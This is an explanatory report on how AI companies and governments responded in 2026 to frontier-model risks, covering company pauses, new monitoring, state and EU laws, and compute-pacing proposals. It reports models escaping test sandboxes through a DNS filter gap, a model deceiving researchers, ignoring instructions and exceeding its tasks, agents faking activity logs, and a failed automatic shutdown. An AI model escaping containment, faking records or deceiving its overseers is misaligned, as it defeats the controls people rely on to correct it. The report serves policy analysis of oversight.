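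The new monitoring may matter more than the two weeks. Detectors check a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers. Work that took 100 units of compute then takes 120, so with a fixed supply of compute, a monitored project gets about a sixth less done. Unlike a pause, the monitoring slows work for as long as it is in use.

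The system was seriously tested within five weeks. On 20 September an internal research model was training on search tasks, with only a stored copy of the web to search. It found a gap in the filter on DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, and used the gap to consult a public chatbot. TechSpot reports that the monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

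OpenAI responded by pausing all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Before the incident, it had argued that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. In a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it admitted that the incident had "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions".

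Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The full halt was probably shorter, because OpenAI stopped the affected run first and decided later on the wider pause, which it announced on 25 September. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for developers kept running throughout. OpenAI also abandoned the affected run and planned to start a new one, which may have cost it more than the pause did.

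Three days after announcing the pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to work much better without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

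OpenAI's own tests prompted this decision, whereas the pauses followed an escape or an attack on somebody else. The decision kept a model with known faults away from the public. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November, so its customers waited at most about seven weeks longer for a better model. However, shelving a release does not prevent accidents inside the laboratory, where both the Hugging Face attack and the September escape began.

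OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also covers the laboratory, with separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release. Frontier training now takes place offline, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These measures address the faults exposed in September, but the 35 seconds are counted from the order, and the long delay in September was between the alarm and somebody stopping the run.

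OpenAI has also written that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* makes a full safety case the eventual goal, meaning an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The paper treats this as an aspiration for now, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

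### Did rivals slow down too?

Better containment at OpenAI would not prevent an escape at Anthropic or Meta. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that both companies had seen similar escapes in their own internal tests. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during cyber testing, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and only two by an OpenAI model.

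Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had escaped a badly configured test environment. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, froze some of its training environments and paused non-essential training. If the report is right, Anthropic slowed part of its work in response to its own accidents rather than to match OpenAI.

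Releases did not slow noticeably. In late October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a large improvement on a model it had announced only two weeks before (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #192*). By 19 November, Google had added two more models and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2.

In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals at a staff meeting in September. But agreements between competitors carry legal risks. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down had already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

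According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says its pauses hurt its competitive position and that a laboratory holding back alone can fall behind. The damage cannot have been very great, since by mid-November its best model was roughly level with Anthropic's. A company can evidently stop for a week or two without falling far behind, but pauses this short hardly change when the most capable models arrive.

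### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, gave up some capability instead of time. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the company had removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of a possible 57.5-point gain.

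The method suits a company that publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as Moonshot did in November. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers, where the company cannot monitor or stop it, so any protection has to be built into the model. Removing the data doesn't seem to have hurt the model much. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all models with public weights on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

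The benefit was also small, because a model that scores 81% is far better at hacking than the one it replaced, and someone with the weights could train it further on the missing material. Moonshot has shown that a company can take this measure without giving up much, but its version left most of the danger in place.

### The race to the top

A careful company might also influence its rivals by example. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives it as a reason for founding Anthropic. A company can publish its safety methods for others to adopt, and publishing detailed analyses of the risks helps the public judge the whole industry.

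Amodei's most specific example is hiring. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and asks each of them to explain this to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. In the race model, precautions would then both lower a team's score and raise it by attracting skilled people.

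This is plausible, because good AI researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them, but the evidence is the recollection of someone with a stake in the answer. Candidates can also only praise practices that are visible from outside, and the other company will copy a practice only if it would rather adopt it than lose the candidate. A company might readily publish a safety report for that reason, but it probably would not hold back a flagship model for three months. The race to the top should therefore spread easy, visible precautions much better than it spreads delays to model releases.

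Amodei accepts that the strategy involves a tension, because a leading company has more influence on others but also speeds up the field by being ahead. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the approach on the whole, and says the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is unconvinced by Amodei's proposals. Karpf grants that Amodei is sincere and that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But Anthropic was winning that race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Karpf also argues that even the embedded evaluators Anthropic invited in would gradually come under the industry's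 influence unless a government required them.

Karpf draws a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain its client Enron. The comparison is a good argument against relying on a company's goodwill, and Anthropic's retreat from its own pledge in February supports it. It is less fair as a description of what Amodei wants, at least by November, when he proposed laws that would bind every frontier developer, including Anthropic. Amodei and Karpf still disagree about how far the industry should shape those laws.

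Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has gone further in his October 2026 essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If all safety-minded staff followed this advice, Amodei's mechanism would fail, because the people most attracted by responsible practices would no longer take jobs at any of these companies.

Whether leaving reduces risk depends on who takes over the work. A researcher who helps make models more capable slows the company a little by leaving, at least until it finds a replacement. But if many engineers who work on safeguards left at once, including whoever might have fixed OpenAI's automatic shutdown before September, the companies would probably continue to train models, with worse safeguards.

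### Who can move a company from inside?

Staff have influence because they are hard to replace and know what happens inside the company. In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI company employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter to the US government. Others have resigned publicly. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. Public attention to AI risk then surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026).

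David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, 2026).

It is hard to tell how much the resignations changed. Siddiqui lists them among the reasons for OpenAI's more cautious tone in September, along with warnings from former researchers and disclosures about agents escaping from tests. OpenAI was also so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position loses less by pausing a training run if it can use some of the chips to serve customers. The more direct cause of the September pause was an escape that OpenAI's own monitors had caught.

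An employee can also resign only once. Resigning draws attention to a problem but removes someone who understood it, and the company can then hire a successor who is less worried about it. A group of employees who threatened to leave over a specific decision would have more bargaining power, because the company could still keep them by changing the decision.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The board could therefore press for a pause that the executives did not want. Christiano, a prominent critic of fast development, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he would need other members' support to form a majority.

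Anthropic's 26 October filing to sell shares to the public shows how a company can limit investors' influence. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, 2026) describes the arrangement, which leaves ordinary shareholders with almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold that share through their own company.

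The founders keep this power even if they give away 80% of their equity, as each has pledged to do. Their power ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power to elect directors has no end date, although it can be amended.

This makes unilateral restraint easier, because shareholders could not vote the founders out if Anthropic cancelled a profitable model. Shareholders also could not remove founders who became reckless, so the arrangement depends on the good judgement of the founders and trustees. Under any share structure, investors can still exert influence by selling their shares or refusing to finance the next data centre.

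Selling shares also forces a company to be more open, because US law requires it to tell buyers about material risks. In its amended filing, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #193*). The warning is useful to regulators as well as investors, but it did not stop the sale.

### How strong has unilateral action been?

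Companies acting alone have been fairly effective against accidents in their own laboratories. Within four months of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI changed how it trains, monitors and stops its most capable models. It also has selfish reasons to keep these changes, since another escape could lead to another investigation and pause. But each company controls only its own share of the danger. If five developers were equally likely to have a catastrophic escape and one of them halved its risk, the total risk would fall by about a tenth.

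One company acting alone has done little to slow the race. OpenAI's two pauses add up to at most 25 days, which is about 7% of a year, and Amodei has in mind a delay of one or two years. Even the 7% figure would hold only if the whole industry had paused with OpenAI, but Google and Anthropic kept releasing models.

The pauses also came after something had gone wrong. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the only example of a frontier developer giving up a major release because of its own tests, and a better model replaced it within weeks. No company has yet held back for many months while a rival took the lead. Anthropic's decision of February 2026 and the clauses in OpenAI's framework suggest that neither company expects to hold back alone.

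## What have laws and voluntary agreements changed so far?

A law binding every frontier developer would weaken one of their main reasons for not holding back alone. By December 2026, California and the European Union had laws on frontier AI in force, New York's was due to take effect in January, and six large companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. So far these measures have mostly changed what companies write down and whom they tell. There is much less evidence that they have changed which models companies build or release.

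### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. According to the California Legislature's summary, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law bans retaliation against employees who report dangers, and the National Law Review notes that whistleblowers who win in court can recover their lawyers' fees.

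According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 only requires developers to describe whether and how they manage risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It doesn't set a standard for how safe a model has to be. The law's main effect is therefore to make a company's own promises legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A fine of that size would matter little to the company in the earlier hypothetical case, which stood to lose $2 billion in sales from a six-month delay.

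A company can also change its promise without the state's approval, but it has to publish the new version within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its central pledge on training in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Because the law punishes broken promises, it gives companies some reason to promise less, although Anthropic attributed its decision to competition rather than to the law.

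Several leading developers had frameworks before 2026, so the existence of these documents is weak evidence that SB 53 changed anything. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the law on other grounds, as a way to gather evidence for later laws. They argue that AI changes so quickly that a legislature may lock in bad rules if it acts early and leave people exposed if it waits. By that standard, SB 53 should be judged on whether California now learns things that companies would otherwise have kept to themselves.

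The law failed its first serious test, the Hugging Face attack. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but an official from that office said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The law has four categories of reportable incident, and three of them require actual harm, from bodily injury upwards. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

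When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR reported in late August that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to establish. OpenAI could still argue that a break-in with little damage and no injuries doesn't show a materially higher risk of mass death. Arnold and Llerena point out that a state often can't judge such a question until it has the information that a report would contain.

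The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI also voluntarily admitted outside investigators. Mission Local reports that the company limited their investigation to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

There is little sign of enforcement either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI may have broken the law by releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported the allegation in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model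 releases*. It is not a finding by a court or regulator. Better evidence may come after 1 January 2027, when the state must begin publishing annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Audits might have exposed OpenAI's weak isolation of its agents, but requiring a shutdown switch does not guarantee that it works, and the one OpenAI had in September 2026 failed.

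The attack did change the politics. OpenAI, which had once fought SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California has since passed two laws on outside assessment. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI systems, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). These laws could supply qualified assessors, but compulsory assessment of frontier models is still only a recommendation.

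### New York copies the gap

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no enforcement to judge yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a weaker final version in March 2026. The law firm MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. They also limited the main duties to developers with revenue above $500 million, as in California.

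New York's law requires similar disclosures to California's SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Arnold and Llerena found that both laws, and a similar one in Illinois, define a critical safety incident in the same way. If the Hugging Face attack falls outside California's definition, New York's shorter deadline would not apply to it either.

New York has one possible remedy. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to write detailed rules. Arnold and Llerena recommend this kind of power because lawmakers can't predict which incidents will matter. How much this power helps will depend on whether the office can and does ask for information about dangerous behaviour before anyone gets hurt.

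### The European Union's stronger powers

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, since August 2025. Its strictest rules cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

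A voluntary code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

The three laws differ most in their penalties:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
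|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A hypothetical company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million under the European rules, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers took effect in August 2026 and are only four months old, so there is little evidence of how regulators will use them. A company that expects regulators to use them has a reason to take more care now, but outsiders cannot easily observe whether it does.

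The code's definition of a serious incident is also broader than California's. It includes serious cybersecurity breaches, which companies should report within five days even if nobody is hurt. This definition fits the Hugging Face attack much better. But the Act's duties apply to models on the European market, and the model mainly responsible for the attack was an unreleased prototype. A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, so OpenAI might have had a duty to report that model's role.

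In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the law postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028. High-risk systems are those with particular uses, such as choosing job applicants or controlling medical devices. The delay gives people less protection from faulty decisions, but it doesn't change the duties for general-purpose models, and those duties matter more for catastrophic risk.

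The clearest responses to the European rules so far are signatures on the code and the documents that go with it. It is reasonable to expect some extra testing as a result, but this is hard to distinguish from testing companies would have done anyway.

### What the White House agreed with companies

The US federal government has relied on companies' cooperation. Before June 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. In June, President Trump signed an executive order on pre-release review, which is also voluntary for companies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as part of a programme to support American AI, alongside the removal of the previous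 administration's "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

Government testers may find faults that a company has missed, especially where they have secret knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks. The evidence that their testing has changed a release is weak. OpenAI cited its own standards when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

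1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
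4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the faults.

This is a sensible design that covers training, which many proposals neglect, as well as release. If each layer independently missed one serious fault in five, all four would miss only 0.2⁴ of them, or one in 625. But the layers are unlikely to fail independently, because the same company pays for them and controls the information available to them. If pressure to launch a product disabled all four at once in one case out of ten, the chance of missing a serious fault would be at least 10%, however well each layer worked the rest of the time.

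A second team of checkers achieves little if executives can ignore it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). METR's investigation had already shown that a company can let in capable outsiders and still keep them away from the most awkward questions.

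The accord has no deadlines and gives no outsider the power to stop a release. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the accord also mentions no consequences for a company that breaks it. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start".

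The accord cannot explain the most visible acts of restraint in 2026, because both of OpenAI's pauses and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra came before it was signed. OpenAI's November safeguards came after the signing, but they mainly addressed faults that its own accidents had exposed. OpenAI already had an internal safety group and a board committee to oversee decisions. The accord could still matter for companies with weaker oversight, and a public promise makes it more embarrassing to abolish a committee later, but two months is too short a time to judge its effect.

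### Lawsuits and a request from the NSA

State attorneys general can take AI companies to court under existing law. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and had served a subpoena on OpenAI by the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that the suit relies on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the public, and on a general ban on unfair competition.

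These older laws could have more effect than SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he considers dangerous (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A court order could govern the laboratory's internal practices, and the lost profits could far exceed $1 million. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

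That reply is a weak defence of OpenAI's conduct, but it points to a limit on what the suit can achieve, since an order against one company would leave its rivals free to carry on until they feared the same treatment. The court has not ruled, and OpenAI had made its main changes to training and monitoring before Bonta sued. The earlier investigation may have encouraged some of those changes, but the escape in September did too, and their effects are hard to separate.

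At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. They allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached users in suicide or violence. A win for the states might lead to safer chatbots, and it would make careless releases more expensive in general. It would do little directly to stop an unreleased model from escaping.

Security agencies can also apply pressure without going to court. In early December, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics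 that protects messages, payments and passwords.

The companies' reply, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), did not announce a pause. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. These safeguards would change what the models do for users, a larger effect than any the accord has been shown to have. But the companies had raised the problem themselves and might have taken the same steps without the request.

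A pause would also have drawbacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that researchers should disclose their findings carefully but not slow their work, because others may make the same discoveries. If they do, people who design defences will need to know about the weaknesses. The NSA's interests are also mixed, since it both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes.

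### Should federal law override the states?

Companies that dislike state laws can ask Congress to replace them. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. A 2025 budget bill included a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, but in December 2025 Trump signed an order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

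Supporters of preemption say that different rules in each state would be expensive to follow and would slow American companies down. They also have a good argument about expertise, since even Arnold and Llerena, who want stronger reporting laws, accept that states often lack the resources and political legitimacy to handle national security. Two California members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they didn't regret it, and Khanna said federal regulation would be better.

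The argument about conflicting rules is weaker for frontier AI than for AI in general. The California, New York and Illinois laws share a definition of reportable incidents, and New York rewrote its Act partly to match California's. California's SB 53 also allows the state to recognise federal reporting rules that are equivalent or stricter, according to the text reproduced by CounselStack. A federal law that set a stronger standard could therefore simplify compliance and reduce risk. The danger is that Congress might replace the state laws with little or nothing.

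AI companies and investors are spending heavily on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are major backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million. It supports a single national AI policy and has campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and opposes overriding state AI laws without a strong federal standard. Employees don't always side with their bosses. Mission Local reports that Wiener's campaign for Congress has benefited from hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

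It is hard to show that this money has changed a particular law. New York did weaken the RAISE Act, but DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's stated objection, which was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The dispute can still affect companies' behaviour before it is settled. A developer that expects Congress to abolish a state law within a year has little reason to comply by redesigning its training or testing, though it may well publish a document.

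## Could governments control how fast frontier AI advances?

None of these American or European measures limits how fast a company may improve its models. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July 2026 statement by employees of the leading AI companies, asks the US government to prepare for the possibility of such limits. It now has 1,386 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI.

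The signatories fear that companies may soon automate AI research and lose control of the results. They say "each company—and country" faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore ask the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

That restraint let people with quite different aims sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that to survive, humanity must coordinate to slow the race. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes another signatory, Dean W. Ball, who has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate".

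The claim about competitive pressure applies less strongly to a country than to a company. The US government could slow all American frontier developers at once, so none would lose ground to another, though they could still lose ground to Chinese developers.

### What would pacing involve?

Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "the problem with getting pacing done is that no one knows what that means", and distinguishes three types of pacing. Input limits reduce the resources, such as compute, that go into improving AI. Safety gates require developers to meet a standard before they continue. Speed limits cap progress over a given period. Leicht thinks lasting control would need all three in sequence.

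Pacing also differs from safety regulation. A government could slow every company down without setting any safety standard, just to give hospitals, software companies and legislators more time to adapt. It could also impose strict safety standards that a well-run company can meet without slowing down.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has published the most detailed set of options. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) offer four: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for harmless uses, a cap on the models that may help with AI research, and a ceiling on risk. They would start with the simplest, then use either the compute shares or the cap as a step towards the risk ceiling. They wrote the proposals in less than a week and call them tentative.

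### Limiting the compute for research

A pause would stop companies from improving their frontier models, including models that only their own staff use. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute on inference for customers. Inspection would then be fairly simple, because any training run would break the rule. Lifland and colleagues see the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

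Requiring companies to divide their compute into set shares would let some research continue. For example, each company might have to use at least 70% of its compute for customer inference and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would not have to decide whether a project counts as safety research, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%. If it used that compute to build a better model, it would give the improvement to its rivals.

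To see how drastic this is, suppose a company has a million identical chips and nobody limits how it uses them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates how such a company might divide its compute, with 7% of the chips idle and 4% running programs that check for misuse. Together these already exceed the 5% left over, so the calculation below leaves idle chips out of the total and counts the misuse checks as part of serving customers.

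| Use of the chips | Without limits | With the 70% and 25% minimums |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 250,000 | at least 651,000 |
| Research that doesn't make models more capable | 40,000 | at least 232,500, with results published |
| Making models more capable, and anything else | 640,000 | at most 46,500 |
| Idle | 70,000 | 70,000 |

The compute for making models more capable falls by about 93%. The company also has to find customers for 2.6 times as many chips, which is easier when demand exceeds supply, as it did when OpenAI stopped accepting new ChatGPT Pro subscribers. But a limit set as a share of a company's chips allows more compute as the company buys more chips. If this company doubled its number of chips every year, the permitted 5% would reach 640,000 chips again in a little under four years.

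Larsen and Dean's proposal is milder. They would limit the share that goes into making models more capable to 15%. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to set up something more durable.

A company could cheat by running research on undeclared chips or by labelling research as something else. It could also train new models on the answers it produces for customers, so that compute in the permitted category still improves its models. Larsen and Dean propose logging every job on every chip, sorting the jobs with both AI and human checks, and having an outside auditor verify the totals. The company might publish the results every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects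 it had classed as harmless.

Larsen and Dean concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company with a 15% cap might really be using 21%, and one with a 5% cap might be using 11%, more than double its cap. Very strict caps therefore need much better auditing than moderate ones.

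The limits could take effect later. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research and encouraging companies to move resources into inference or safety work only once they cross one. This would avoid restricting companies needlessly if the danger never appeared, but somebody would have to notice in time that a company had crossed a threshold, while research was speeding up.

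### Speed limits on AI that improves AI

Lifland and colleagues' third option is to bar companies from using a model for AI research until some time after it finishes training, perhaps nine months. A model that finished training in January could start helping in October. People would have longer to study each model before it was used this way, and it would take longer for AI systems to become capable of sabotaging the research or aligning their successors with themselves.

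In November 2026, Amodei proposed a shorter wait as part of an outline for a federal law. The outline has five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. For "perhaps 60 to 90 days", the law would bar a model with significantly greater capabilities from helping to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

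Anthropic then adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between the recommended wait and the adopted one to investor pressure to keep up in the race. The company had just gone public, and its share price had briefly fallen below the initial $83. A law would apply the longer recommended wait to Anthropic's rivals as well.

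Anthropic also postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. A delay without an incident is better evidence of voluntary restraint than a pause after an accident, but this one is only weeks long, and Anthropic's other research continued.

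The AI Futures Project has estimated what several of these measures would achieve. Its forecasts come from a model with many uncertain assumptions, and all are medians except the compute cap's.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
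| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months to the same two points |
| 15% cap on compute for making models more capable | About a year until an intelligence explosion |

The rule would delay automated AI research by only about one waiting period, even though every new model would have to wait, because researchers can keep working with the previous model in the meantime. It would delay the later milestone more, because each model would arrive a little later and have less time to help with the next. Lifland welcomes the 60- to 90-day wait but wants a longer one.

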